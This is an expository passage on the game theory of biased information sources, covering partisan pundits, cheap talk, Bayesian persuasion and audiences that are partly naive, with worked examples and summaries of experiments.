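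Under the model's assumptions, a like-minded pundit has hardly any reason to lie, even though this result seems to imply that such lies are good for the voter. A voter who believes an accurate report, and votes as well as possible given that belief, already votes as the pundit would wish. Distortion can't improve that vote, and it carries a penalty. The pundit would distort only if they expected the voter to respond badly to the truth, for instance by underreacting to it.

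The result also requires the ally to be addressing people with exactly the voter's preferences. The proof compares the effects of reports on that voter, but a television pundit may be trying to influence someone else. In Cohen and colleagues' example of the four possible news items, suppose that each voter's support for a candidate equals the match they expect. A liberal pundit, who loses little by distorting the news, learns that the candidate supports guns. The liberal's expected match with this candidate is 0.8. If conservatives heard the news, their support would be 4.7, far more than the pundit wants. If the pundit tells them instead that the candidate supports the safety net, their support drops to 0.6. A liberal voter who overhears this and believes it, because the pundit is a fellow liberal, will support the candidate at 4.5 when the evidence warrants 0.8.

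Cohen and colleagues suggest that the ally result helps explain why partisans prefer partisan news. Reports from an ally are easy to process because the reader doesn't have to decode them. This explanation fits a newsletter for committed supporters better than a campaign aimed at undecided voters.

The second experiment on motivated advice tested whether people trust an adviser more when the adviser's interests match their own. Its 555 participants read nearly the same stories, but what benefited the adviser now benefited the listener too. In the credit card story, the adviser and listener would split the referral bonus equally. Larger bonuses made people trust the recommendation more. Average ratings correlated with the model's predictions at 0.96 in all three scenarios, but correlated negatively with the rule of thumb's predictions, from −0.21 to −0.59.

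A rule that always discounts incentives therefore fails. The researchers acknowledge that people may still switch between simple rules depending on the situation. They also made the shared interest hard to miss by explaining it to participants before the ratings and excluding 83 people who did not understand it. Outside the laboratory, readers often have to guess whether a source's interests match their own. Neither experiment included an adviser who would gain from the listener's loss, so neither tested the fourth result.

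### When an opponent's bad news helps a candidate

A reader who doubts that a source is competent or honest may ignore its report. The report will push the reader toward the opposite conclusion only if it is more likely to appear when the evidence points the other way. This can happen when the source's preferences oppose the reader's. Cohen and colleagues prove that the same report can lower a trusting voter's support for a candidate and raise a suspicious voter's. They assume that the voter knows the pundit's preferences, and that any news about a candidate that pleases the voter displeases the pundit, and vice versa.

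Suppose the pundit in the three-item example likes exactly the candidates who are bad for the voter. When the evidence is +, the candidate is probably good for the voter and bad for the pundit, so the pundit wants the voter's support to fall. When the evidence is −, the pundit wants the voter's support to rise. When the evidence is 0, the pundit has no reason to distort. If distorting is easy enough, the pundit always publishes − for + and + for −. A suspicious voter who sees a − concludes that the evidence was +, and the voter's belief that the candidate is good rises from 1/2 to 6/7. If the pundit publishes + instead, that belief falls from 1/2 to 1/7.

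A pundit who always wants low support, whatever the candidate is like, does not produce this reversal. That pundit publishes − when the evidence is −, so a − always contains some real bad news. Under every pattern of cost in the three-item example, the suspicious voter's belief after a − is at most 1/2. A reversal requires an opponent who would conceal a bad candidate's faults as readily as a good candidate's merits. News that the candidate took bribes may not cause a reversal either, since it would displease both sides.

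The voter also has to think that the pundit is probably lying. If the pundit swaps + and − with probability q and is otherwise accurate, the voter's belief in "good" after a − is (1 + 5q)/7, which is above 1/2 only when q is above 1/2.

Cohen and colleagues avoid this requirement by assuming that the reported item is so rare that a report of it is almost certainly false. In their example, a candidate has a 0.3% chance of supporting Cthulhu and a 12.5% chance of supporting the safety net. Suppose a conservative pundit tells liberals that a candidate supports Cthulhu whenever the candidate supports the safety net, and otherwise reports accurately. About one in 43 of these accusations is then true, and a liberal who knows the pundit's habits raises the expected match from 2.1 to 4.3. If the pundit instead makes the accusation against candidates who support motherhood, which is much more common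 and which liberals don't find particularly attractive, the expected match rises only to 2.4. The voter therefore needs to know which news the pundit is hiding, not just that the pundit is hiding something.

### Why a reversal does not last

The reversal depends on the pundit's mistake about the audience. Step-by-step reasoning shows what happens as each side catches up with the other:

| Level | Opponent's report when the evidence is + or − | Voter's belief in "good" after a report of + or − |
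|---|---|---|
| 0 | + or − | 6/7 or 1/7 |
| 1 | − or + | 1/7 or 6/7 |
| 2 | + or − | 6/7 or 1/7 |
| 3 | − or + | 1/7 or 6/7 |

The level-1 voter takes every report to mean its opposite. The level-2 opponent expects this and can mislead that voter by telling the truth, which also avoids the penalty for distortion. The level-2 voter expects the truth and believes it, which makes swapping attractive again, and the cycle repeats without end.

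In equilibrium, a − report cannot leave voters thinking better of the candidate than a + report would. If it did, the opponent would do best to report honestly, and voters who knew that would treat a − as bad news again. When false reports carry no penalty, a report from an opponent whose preferences are exactly opposed can convey no information in equilibrium. With a small penalty, reports become slightly informative. If the opponent can only swap + and − or report accurately, it must swap slightly less than half the time, so that reports keep just enough of their literal meaning to make lying worth the penalty.

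Crawford (2003), in *Lying for Strategic Advantage*, analysed a similar problem in which each side tries to hide what it is going to do. Before invading Normandy in 1944, the Allies feinted at Calais. A German commander who believed the feint would have defended Calais, and one who assumed the opposite would have defended Normandy. But if the Allies had expected the Germans to assume the opposite, they could have landed at Calais. In Crawford's model, messages about intentions do not directly affect payoffs, and some players may be boundedly rational, meaning that they reason about the other side only to a limited extent. In some leading cases there is only one equilibrium, in which lying still works because rational players exploit the boundedly rational ones, though they are not fooled themselves.

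By the same reasoning, reversal can persist among a minority of readers. Suppose some readers take the opposing pundit's reports at face value and the rest read them backwards. Swapping + and − moves the two groups by equal amounts in opposite directions. If distortion carries no penalty, the pundit therefore gains from it as long as believers are more than half of the audience, and has no reason to adapt to the others.

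### Evidence on bad news that backfires

Cohen and colleagues based their model partly on an experiment by Redlawsk (2002), in which participants took longer to read negative information about a candidate they liked and could end up liking the candidate more. Political psychologists usually explain this by *motivated reasoning*, in which people who want to keep an opinion argue against unwelcome news and recall whatever supports their view.

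Redlawsk, Civettini and Emmerson (2010), in *The Affective Tipping Point*, tested how much bad news it takes to end this reaction. They recruited 207 people in eastern Iowa for a simulated presidential primary, and 189 provided usable data. For 25 minutes, participants chose headlines on a changing screen and read about four fictional candidates from their own party. After about seven minutes, they rated the candidates on a scale from 0 to 100. The software then randomly assigned them to one of five groups and altered 0, 10, 20, 40 or 80% of the available information, depending on the group, to clash with their preferences. For example, a supporter of abortion rights might read that a favoured candidate opposed them. Participants rated the candidates three more times.

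Redlawsk and colleagues report that a little bad news strengthened support for a candidate people liked, and that a larger amount weakened it. Participants also became more anxious as they approached the tipping point. The study had only about 38 people per group. Even participants who saw no planted bad news rated their favourite slightly higher by the end, so the test is whether a little bad news raises ratings more than none does.

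The experiment has two problems as evidence for suspicious voters. The headlines generally named no source, so participants had no known opponent whose motives they could consider. The model also doesn't easily explain the tipping point. Suppose that, in the three-item example, a voter thinks a pundit always swaps + and − with probability 0.7 and is always accurate otherwise. One − raises belief in "good" from 0.50 to 0.64, and a second raises it to 0.69. Further bad news from this pundit moves it closer to 0.70 but never lowers it. Support would fall only if something else happened, such as a source the voter trusts confirming the bad news.

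Besides motivated reasoning, strong prior beliefs are another alternative explanation. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, point out that partisans usually believe what they would like to be true, so these beliefs can produce the same judgements as wishful thinking. They describe a 2024 experiment in which Celniker and Ditto asked people whether they thought a policy worked and whether they supported it, then had them judge the quality of a study of that policy. Both beliefs and preferences influenced the judgements. Hutmacher and colleagues also cite several studies in which people did respond to evidence, and conclude that how lopsided the response is depends on the conditions. Bad news about a candidate may therefore not always backfire among supporters. A direct test of the suspicious-voter explanation would attribute the same bad news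 to an ally, a neutral source or an opponent. Cohen and colleagues proposed testing their predictions with the same kind of simulated campaign.

The best evidence that readers' expectations about a source can reverse a message's effect comes from a non-political game in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2021). Participants acted as judges, deciding whether five hidden sticks, each between 1 and 9 inches long, averaged more or less than 5 inches. Two contestants could see the sticks, and each could reveal one. One contestant earned a reward if the judge decided "longer" and the other if the judge decided "shorter", and the judge knew this.

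Before judging, participants looked at an example set of sticks measuring 2, 4, 7, 8 and 9 inches and said which one each contestant would show. Of the 723 people in the analysis, 485 expected contestants to show their strongest stick, and 238 expected something weaker. Participants then saw a contestant's first stick and moved a slider that ran from 0 to 100, where 50 was neutral. When the evidence was weak, such as a 6-inch stick from the contestant who wanted "longer", those who had expected the strongest stick moved away from the contestant's claim, to an average of 34.7. The others stayed close to neutral, with an average of 50.1.

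The first group's reaction makes sense. A 6-inch stick is slightly longer than the midpoint, so at face value it favours "longer". But if it is the longest the contestant has, the other four are no longer than 6 inches, and the whole set probably averages about 4.

This reversal holds up better than the one in the suspicious-voter model because the contestants could not lie. A contestant who knows that judges will count a 6-inch stick as evidence against the claim still cannot produce a 9-inch one, and showing a shorter stick would make things worse. So contestants still do best by showing their longest stick when everyone understands the strategy. In the political version, if a voter trusts a candidate's opponent to report only true facts and to pick the most damaging one, the voter may be reassured when the worst the opponent can find is an unpaid parking ticket.

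Participants' own answers determined their groups, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how much attention they paid, although Barnett and colleagues used strict attention checks. Everyone also answered the question about the contestants' strategies before acting as judge, which may have prompted some of them to think about motives. The comparison with rival theories was close. A model that allowed for what each participant expected of the contestants scored −16.4 on a measure where lower is better. The best model without social reasoning, in which people compare evidence with a minimum acceptable strength, scored −13.3, and both scores had standard errors of more than 9. The 15-point gap between the two groups is clearer evidence of social reasoning, since a theory that ignores the source would not predict one.

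## Strategic information transmission when nobody is fooled

Most of the slanted reports discussed so far depended on somebody's mistake. Crawford and Sobel worked out how much a source can communicate when neither side is wrong about the other. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of a game theory course at MIT, recalls that the economist Thomas Schelling noted in 1960 that costless messages work differently between allies than between opponents. Crawford and Sobel wanted to understand the cases in between.

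Their source knows the state exactly, its messages are cheap talk, and both sides know the preference gap b. In the simplest version, the state x is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and both sides have the squared losses described earlier. The best action is x for the audience and x + b for the source. For example, x could be the future price of a share, where 1 is the highest price anyone considers possible.

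### Why nobody can believe an exact report

An analyst with bias b = 0.1 exaggerates by another 0.1 each time investors learn to correct for the last exaggeration, as in step-by-step reasoning.

No choice of wording makes an exact forecast credible. Suppose the analyst and investors share a code in which every price has its own message. An analyst who expects a price of 0.5 can send the message for 0.6, and investors will do exactly what the analyst wants. The analyst would break any such code, so investors who understand the analyst's motives cannot rely on one.

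The argument holds only if the source can shade its report by a small amount. When the scale is coarse, honest reports can be credible even though the source is biased. Wolitzky gives an example in which the state can only be 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4, and the bias b is 3/16. If the source sees 0, reports 1/4 and is believed, the audience's action is 1/16 from the source's ideal. An honest report would leave it 3/16 away, so the source lies. But if b were 1/8 or less, the smallest available lie would overshoot the source's ideal by at least as much as honesty falls short of it, and the audience could believe exact reports.

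### Why the source names only a range

Some information does get through on the continuous scale. Suppose the analyst has two messages, "low" and "high", and investors respond to them with actions of 0.15 and 0.65. The analyst prefers whichever action is closer to x + 0.1. The midpoint between the actions is 0.40, so the analyst says "high" when x is above 0.3 and "low" when it is below. Investors who know this take "low" to mean a price between 0 and 0.3, with an average of 0.15, and "high" to mean a price between 0.3 and 1, with an average of 0.65. These averages match the investors' actions, so neither side has a reason to change.

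Every equilibrium of the game has this form. Between any two actions, the source's preference switches from the lower to the higher at a single state, t, so the states that lead to the same action form an interval. The number of actions the source can bring about is also limited, because any two must be at least 2b apart. At the switching state, the source's ideal action, t + b, lies halfway between the two actions. The lower action cannot be above t, because all the states that lead to it are below t, so it is at least b below the halfway point.

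To find the intervals, call their boundaries t₀ = 0, t₁, t₂ and so on up to t_N = 1. The audience's best action within an interval is its midpoint. A source whose state falls exactly on a boundary tᵢ must be indifferent between the midpoints on either side, so its ideal action tᵢ + b is equally far from both:

(tᵢ − tᵢ₋₁)/2 + b = (tᵢ₊₁ − tᵢ)/2 − b

Multiplying by 2 and rearranging gives

tᵢ₊₁ − tᵢ = (tᵢ − tᵢ₋₁) + 4b

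Each interval is 4b longer than the one before. If the first has length L, the N lengths add up to NL + 4b(1 + 2 + … + (N − 1)), which is NL + 2N(N − 1)b. That sum must equal 1, and L must be positive, so N intervals are possible only if

2N(N − 1)b < 1

With b = 0.1, two intervals are possible because 2 × 2 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.4, which is less than 1, but three are not because 2 × 3 × 2 × 0.1 = 1.2. For two intervals, 2L + 0.4 = 1, so L = 0.3, the boundary used in the example.

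The audience's expected squared error within an interval of length L is L²/12, and the state falls in that interval with probability L. For b = 0.1 the total is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031. With no message at all, investors would choose 0.5 every time and have an expected squared error of 1/12, about 0.083. Jain and Roy (2026), in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice*, give the general formula, 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3, which produces the last column here:

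| Preference gap b | Most intervals possible | Boundaries between them | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 | 0.016 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.031 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.061 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.083 |

Once b reaches 1/4, the source conveys nothing, even though it and the audience both want a higher action when the state is higher. Its incentive to exaggerate is too strong for it to credibly report even whether the state is high or low.

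The intervals are shorter at the bottom of the scale because the source wants higher actions. Reporting "low" goes against its interest, so that report is credible and fairly precise, while "high" covers everything from 0.3 to 1.

Jain and Roy apply the result to a firm whose regional manager wants more factory capacity than headquarters does, especially when demand is strong. In their main example, if headquarters published a full forecast of demand, the manager's report could distinguish five levels of local conditions after a weak forecast but could convey nothing about them after a strong one. The forecast contains no information about local conditions, but it changes how much the manager would gain by exaggerating them.

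### Babbling and the choice of equilibrium

The game always has an equilibrium, which game theorists call *babbling*, in which the source's message is unrelated to the state and the audience ignores it. The source loses nothing by sending meaningless messages that will be ignored anyway, and the audience is right to ignore them. With b = 0.05, equilibria with one, two and three intervals all exist.

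Crawford and Sobel's first theorem, which covers general preferences, includes the claim that if an equilibrium with N intervals exists, so does one with any smaller number of intervals. The theorem is correct, but their proof contained mistakes. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) uses a counterexample to show the mistakes and corrects them. In the uniform case, the claim follows directly from the condition on N, since a smaller N makes the left-hand side smaller.

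Crawford and Sobel expected people to settle on the equilibrium with the most intervals, because both sides prefer it before the source learns the state. Once the source knows the state, it may prefer an equilibrium with fewer intervals. For example, an analyst with b = 0.1 who sees 0.4 would like investors to choose 0.5. Investors choose 0.5 in the babbling equilibrium, but they choose 0.65 when the analyst reports "high" in the two-interval equilibrium.

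Ying Chen, Navin Kartik and Sobel (2008) offer another argument for the most informative equilibrium. In their test, an equilibrium passes if a source that sees the lowest possible state would not want to prove it, even if it could. With b = 0.1, a source that sees 0 wants an action of 0.1. Babbling gives it 0.5, so it would rather prove the truth and get 0, and babbling fails the test. The two-interval equilibrium gives it 0.15, which it prefers to 0, so that equilibrium passes. But the test is an extra assumption about which outcomes are plausible, and babbling still meets the definition of equilibrium.

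### Less information, but no average error

The model predicts that a preference gap destroys information without biasing beliefs. In the example, investors choose 0.15 with probability 0.3 and 0.65 with probability 0.7, so their average action is 0.045 + 0.455 = 0.5, which is also the average price. They are also right on average after each message, since each action is the average of the states that lead to that message. They can still be far off in a single case, such as when x is 0.31 and they choose 0.65.

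The source is worse off because of its own bias. With quadratic losses, its expected loss is the audience's mean squared error plus b², which is 0.041 in the example. If investors could trust it to report exactly, its expected loss would be only 0.010. Its wish to exaggerate gains it nothing on average and prevents it from informing investors fully.

The model makes no prediction about slant, because the words are arbitrary. Sobel proves that swapping the messages in an equilibrium of a cheap-talk game, and swapping the audience's responses to match, gives another equilibrium. The analyst could announce 0.15 and 0.65, with no slant on average. Announcing 0.9 and 1.0 would give an average slant of +0.47, and announcing 0 and 0.1 would give −0.43. Investors would hold the same beliefs in all three cases. Dean (2017), in *Cheap Talk*, lecture slides from Columbia University, suggests using the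 names of football teams as messages.

Sobel also shows that one can read every equilibrium of Crawford and Sobel's game as honest but incomplete, with the source truthfully naming the interval. In an informative equilibrium, one can also relabel the messages so that every statement is a lie. Srivastava, Mylovanov and Vohra (2024), in *Bayesian Bullshit*, therefore say that the standard model of cheap talk has no liars, since a lie must violate an agreed meaning. Blume, Lai and Lim (2017), in a survey of experiments on such games, point out that naming one's interval is not an obviously natural way to talk. That raises the question of how two strangers would come to share such a code.

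The prediction that a source with a large conflict of interest conveys no information also depends on there being only one thing to talk about. Wolitzky describes an example by Archishman Chakraborty and Rick Harbaugh in which a seller has two products and wants the customer to buy either one. The value to the customer of each product, and of buying nothing, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The customer has no reason to believe the seller's claims that a product is good. But the seller doesn't care which product the customer chooses, and so can credibly say which is better. This raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Wolitzky notes that the result may be fragile because it relies on the seller being exactly indifferent. Any private reason to favour one product could decide the recommendation.

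### A source that commits itself in advance

The analyst would do better if investors could trust exact reports, so it would gain from a binding promise to report honestly. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) studies a source that can bind itself in this way. The source chooses a reporting rule before it learns anything, the audience sees the rule, and the source cannot distort or hide what the rule produces. Crawford and Sobel's analyst would choose complete honesty, because its loss is the investors' error plus a fixed amount. Other sources do better with a partly informative rule.

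"Bayesian Persuasion" uses the example of a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to be right and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, such as which tests to order and which witnesses to call, and must by law report the results in full.

With no investigation the judge always acquits, and a conclusive investigation leads to convictions 30% of the time. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty and does so 3/7 of the time when the defendant is innocent. Out of 100 defendants, it points to guilt for all 30 who are guilty and for 30 of the 70 who are innocent. A judge who sees that result believes the defendant is guilty with probability 1/2, which is just enough to convict. The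 judge is certain that the other 40 defendants are innocent. The judge therefore convicts 60% of defendants while knowing that 70% of all defendants are innocent.

The judge's beliefs are still right on average, because 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. Bayes' rule fixes only that average, so the prosecutor can choose how beliefs spread around it. The spread helps the prosecutor because the judge convicts once the belief in guilt reaches 0.5. Lowering that belief from 0.3 to 0 loses the prosecutor nothing, since the judge would have acquitted anyway, while raising it to 0.5 gains a conviction.

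The judge gains nothing from the investigation. The judge's decisions here are correct for 70 defendants in 100 (30 convictions and 40 acquittals), the same number as if the judge had acquitted everyone.

Everything depends on the prosecutor's being unable to alter the result. Suppose a prosecutor privately learned whether each defendant was guilty and could say anything. He would say "guilty" every time, and a judge who knew this would ignore him and acquit everyone. A judge who took his word as the result of a conclusive investigation would convict everyone:

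| Prosecutor and judge | Convictions per 100 defendants | Innocent people convicted | Judge's average belief in guilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free to say anything, decoding judge | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Committed to a conclusive investigation | 30 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Committed to the prosecutor's best investigation | 60 | 30 | 0.3 |
| Free to say anything, face-value judge | 100 | 70 | 1.0 |

Kamenica and Gentzkow show that no other form of communication gives the source a larger gain than this kind of commitment, so 60 convictions is the maximum. The last row exceeds it only because that judge does not reason as their theory requires.

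Commitment is a strong assumption for a pundit, who can look at the evidence and then decide what to publish. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest settings where it fits better. American prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused, medical journals require researchers to register clinical trials before enrolling anyone, and a school may fix a coarse grading policy for all its students. Many real sources probably fall between cheap talk and full commitment. Eilat and Neeman (2023) model the full range by adding a penalty for deception.

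### Inflated language and people who are deceived

Neither benchmark accounts for what the SEC alleged about Merrill Lynch's ratings. The SEC also cited LifeMinders, an online marketing firm whose banking business Merrill Lynch was seeking. *Deceived while Rational?* (Crawford, 2019) repeats an account in which Blodget publicly kept the share at 2 for the short run and 1 for the long run while its price fell from $22.69 to between $3 and $5, and privately told colleagues in writing that he thought it was terrible. If all investors had corrected for the bank's motives, they would not have been misled on average, and inflated ratings would have gained the bank nothing over plain ones.

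Kartik and colleagues point out that if bias only reduced how much information a firm could convey, financial firms would choose to split their research and banking divisions into separate companies without being forced to. But if some investors believe what they read, a firm profits from the conflict of interest and may keep it.

Crawford, who helped found the theory, says that equilibrium does not explain systematic deception. He says it also does not explain why sources tend to lie in the direction that would move a believing audience their way, even though messages with reversed meanings would work equally well in equilibrium. Experiments support the prediction that less information gets through as the preferences of source and audience move apart. But in these experiments, sources are more truthful and audiences more trusting than any equilibrium allows.

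## Audiences in which only some people are naive

Kartik and colleagues' model combines the listener in Crawford and Sobel's model, who always corrects for the source's motives, with the naive listener Cohen and colleagues' pundit expects, who never does. The source knows the probability α that its listener is naive, but not which kind of listener it has. As in cheap talk, there is no penalty for lying, and for now the scale has no top or bottom.

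### Why the source reports x + b/α

Suppose the source follows a rule μ(x) that gives a different report for every state, so a decoding listener can recover the state exactly. A source in state x could also send the report that belongs to some other state, z. The decoding listener would then choose z and the naive one μ(z), while the source wants x + b from both. Its expected payoff is

−(1 − α)(z − x − b)² − α(μ(z) − x − b)²

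The rule is an equilibrium only if z = x is the source's best choice. Setting the derivative with respect to z to zero gives

−2(1 − α)(z − x − b) − 2α(μ(z) − x − b)μ′(z) = 0

where μ′(z) is how fast the report rises with the state. Putting z = x and rearranging gives

(1 − α)b = α(μ(x) − x − b)μ′(x)

The left side is the source's gain from exaggerating slightly more to a decoding listener, whose action is always b too low for its taste. The right side is its loss from a naive listener. The two can balance only if the naive listener's action is already higher than the source wants. If the slant is a constant s, then μ(x) = x + s and μ′(x) = 1, so (1 − α)b = α(s − b), and therefore s = b/α. The source reports

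μ(x) = x + b/α

Suppose an analyst with b = $10 expects a share to be worth $100 and thinks half of investors are naive. The analyst announces $120. A decoding investor subtracts $20 and acts on $100, which is $10 lower than the analyst wants, while a naive investor acts on $120, which is $10 higher. Announcing $121 would move the decoding investor $1 closer to what the analyst wants and the naive investor $1 further from it.

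If only a quarter of investors are naive, the analyst gains by announcing more than $120, because a decoding investor is now three times as likely as a naive one. The analyst stops gaining from further exaggeration when the naive investor's action is three times as far from the analyst's ideal as the decoding investor's, which happens at $140. With one naive investor in ten, the analyst announces $200. Fewer naive people mean more exaggeration because only the naive investor's overreaction restrains the analyst. This equilibrium therefore does not exist when there are no naive investors.

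The pundit in the three-item example, by contrast, became more honest as readers became harder to persuade, because they gave each report less weight and the pundit gained less from distorting it. Decoding investors instead subtract a fixed amount from the forecast, so each extra dollar in it still raises their estimate by a dollar. Whether scepticism makes sources more honest therefore depends on whether sceptics give reports less weight or subtract a fixed amount from them.

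Partial scepticism doesn't help. If the partially naive investors in Kartik and colleagues' model subtract $5 from every forecast, the analyst announces $125 instead of $120, and if they subtract a fifth, the analyst announces $150. The investors end up at $120 in both cases.

To decode the report correctly, an investor needs to know both the analyst's preference gap and the analyst's estimate of the proportion of naive investors. An investor who wrongly thinks the estimate is 40% subtracts $25 instead of $20 and undervalues the stock at $95.

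### One listener or a crowd

A published forecast reaches many investors at once, and the analyst may care only about their average response, for instance because it sets the share price. That average is (1 − α)x + αμ(x), and setting it equal to x + b again gives μ(x) = x + b/α. With a single listener, the source chooses this message as a compromise between two outcomes it dislikes, whereas with a crowd, the naive investors' errors are just large enough to bring the average to the analyst's target. If half of the market acts on $100 and half on $120, the average is the $110 that the analyst wanted.

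With one listener, the source's expected loss is b²(1/α − 1). For b = $10, this is 100 when α is 0.5 and 900 when α is 0.1. With a crowd, the loss is zero for any α above zero. Teaching some investors to decode would therefore leave the average response just as inflated, as long as a few naive investors remained, because their responses would account for all of the inflation.

This result stops being believable when the naive share is very small. If 1% of investors are naive, the analyst has to announce $1,100 for a $100 share, and those investors have to act on it. The model also gives every investor's response equal weight, but in a real market the investors who decode the announcement may have more money.

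A lowest possible state, such as a share price of zero, changes the result for a single listener but not for a crowd. In that case, Kartik and colleagues select the equilibrium in which the source slants by only b at the lowest state, and the slant rises towards b/α as the state rises. With b = $10 and α = 0.5, the slant is $10 for a worthless share, $15 for one worth about $2 and $19 for one worth about $14.

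### When the scale has a top

Analysts' ratings stop at "buy", and exam marks stop at 100%. Ottaviani and Squintani study scales with such limits, assuming that a naive person would not believe a figure beyond the end of the scale, such as six stars out of five. If the state x is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1, with b = 0.1 and α = 0.5, the formula gives a report of x + 0.2, which exceeds the top of the scale when x is above 0.8.

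In the equilibrium, the source reports x + 0.2 when the state x is at most 0.76, and reports 1 when x is higher. Listeners who decode the reports subtract 0.2 from any report up to 0.96. They infer from a report of 1 that the state is between 0.76 and 1, and choose the midpoint, 0.88.

The cut-off has to be the state at which the source doesn't mind which of the two reports it sends. At 0.76 it wants an action of 0.86:

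| Report | Naive listener's action | Decoding listener's action | Source's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 0.96 (0.10 too high) | 0.76 (0.10 too low) | ½ × 0.0100 + ½ × 0.0100 = 0.0100 |
| 1 | 1.00 (0.14 too high) | 0.88 (0.02 too high) | ½ × 0.0196 + ½ × 0.0004 = 0.0100 |

From the source's point of view, jumping to 1 makes the naive listener's error worse but almost eliminates the decoding listener's error. Above 0.76 the source prefers to jump. If the naive share is below 1/4, the top part of the scale splits into two or more intervals, each 4b longer than the one below, as in Crawford and Sobel's game. The source's reports for these intervals differ slightly and are all close to 1.

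Ottaviani and Squintani point out that experiments show the same pattern of inflated reports that bunch at the top and convey little there. In Cai and Wang's experiment, sources sent the highest number 57% of the time when the preference gap was large. But a level-1 source with a gap of 4 would send it 60% of the time, so that figure does not show which account is right. Bunching does not prove naivety either, because Morgan and Stocken (2003) found precise low reports and vague high ones in a model where every investor is fully strategic but unsure whether the analyst is biased. Unlike naive investors, theirs are right on average.

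The equilibrium also depends on how decoding listeners would react to reports that the source never sends, which in this example are those below 0.2 and those between 0.96 and 1. Ottaviani and Squintani assume that they would take an unused low report to mean the highest state and an unused high one to mean the lowest. This is peculiar, but something like it is necessary at the bottom of the scale. If decoding listeners took a report of 0.1 to mean 0, a source in state 0 would send it, because the naive listener would choose exactly what the source wants and the decoding listener would still choose 0. Letting the slant start at b and climb, as Kartik and colleagues do, would remove this problem. In this example the slant would reach 0.19 by a state of 0.14, so the rest of the scale would hardly change.

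### Who gains from naive listeners

If everyone is naive, the source reports x + 0.1 for states up to 0.9 and 1 above that. The listeners' expected squared error is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1³/3 = 0.0093. When everyone decodes, it is 0.031 even in the most informative equilibrium. The same calculation for audiences in between, still with b = 0.1, gives:

| Naive share | Slant | Exact reports up to | Squared error, naive | Squared error, decoding | Average over everyone |
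|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.009 | – | 0.009 |
| 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.83 | 0.016 | 0.0004 | 0.012 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.035 | 0.0012 | 0.018 |
| 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.087 | 0.0037 | 0.029 |
| 0 | arbitrary | none | – | 0.031 | 0.031 |

An audience of believers in effect lets the source choose its action, which is wrong by 0.1 nearly every time but follows the state closely. A fully decoding audience insists on being right on average, and as a result it receives only a vague "low" or "high". An audience that could bind itself in advance would do better than the believers by following the source up to 0.9 and never going higher, which would reduce its expected squared error to 0.0087.

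Ottaviani and Squintani show that both kinds of listener do better as the naive share rises, so teaching some people to decode reports hurts the others. If a campaign cuts the naive share from 0.75 to 0.5, squared error falls from 0.016 to 0.0012 for the people who learn to decode. For those who remain naive, it rises from 0.016 to 0.035 because the source now exaggerates more. People who could already decode lose slightly because exact reports now stop at 0.76 instead of 0.83. The average squared error over everyone rises from 0.012 to 0.018.

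Ottaviani and Squintani conclude that it may be better to reduce the preference gap, for example by setting up expert bodies with no ties to lobbies. If the gap b falls from 0.1 to 0.05 while half of the audience stays naive, the naive listeners' squared error falls from 0.035 to 0.009, and listeners who decode the message gain too.

### How far the welfare results reach

These results need a modest preference gap. For any b up to 1, the squared error of a fully naive audience is b² − 2b³/3:

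| Preference gap b | Everyone naive | Everyone decodes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.009 | 0.031 |
| 0.2 | 0.035 | 0.061 |
| 0.3 | 0.072 | 0.083 |
| 0.4 | 0.117 | 0.083 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.083 |

Once the gap exceeds about a third of the scale, people would do better to ignore the source than to believe it. Naivety can therefore benefit an audience when an adviser's interests mostly match its own. It does not help with propaganda from a campaigner who wants maximum support whatever the truth, because that campaigner's gap is at least 1.

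The finding that the campaign does harm overall also depends on measuring harm by squared error. When the naive share falls from 1 to 0.5, the average belief bias over the whole audience falls only from 0.095 to 0.090. Education leaves about the same total error but concentrates it in fewer people, and squaring gives a few large errors more weight than many small ones. If harm were proportional to the size of the error, the campaign would do roughly no harm overall, although the people who stayed naive would still be worse off. The source's own quadratic loss matters too, because it makes each further unit of exaggeration to a naive listener hurt the source more than the last.

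The third condition is the choice of equilibrium. Ottaviani and Squintani prove that if the naive share is small enough, every interval equilibrium of Crawford and Sobel's game remains an equilibrium. With b = 0.1, the source can report 0.15 for states below 0.3 and 0.65 for states above. Naive listeners then act as decoding listeners do and are right on average, so educating them makes no difference. For this equilibrium to hold, decoding listeners would have to take a report of 0.70 instead of 0.65 as a sign that the state was lower. Ottaviani and Squintani call such beliefs somewhat implausible and prefer the equilibrium with exact reports.

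But that equilibrium does not exist for every naive share. With b = 0.1 and a naive share of 0.2, a source in state 1 would rather report a figure just under 0.5, because listeners who decode reports would take that unused report to mean 1. The change from 0.3 to 0 in the table of naive shares is therefore not smooth, and the model does not clearly predict what happens as the last naive people learn to decode.

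Naive people can reverse the direction of the slant. *Troll Farms* (2024) models a sender who plants messages among voters to help a government. If all voters take this into account, the sender does best by sending anti-government messages to the government's own supporters, since fake criticism makes real criticism less credible. But naive supporters would believe the fake criticism and vote against the government. If the sender cannot single them out, even a small naive share makes pro-government messages the better choice. If anti-government messages are cheaper, however, the sender still chooses them when the naive share is low enough.

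### Adding honest sources

Some sources tell the truth even when lying would benefit them, and listeners cannot always tell which sources these are. *Perturbed communication games with honest senders and naive receivers* (Chen, 2011) models communication in which the source may be honest and the listener may be naive. Strategic sources exaggerate, strategic listeners are sceptical, and reports cluster. Strategic listeners may also respond to a bolder claim with a more moderate action.

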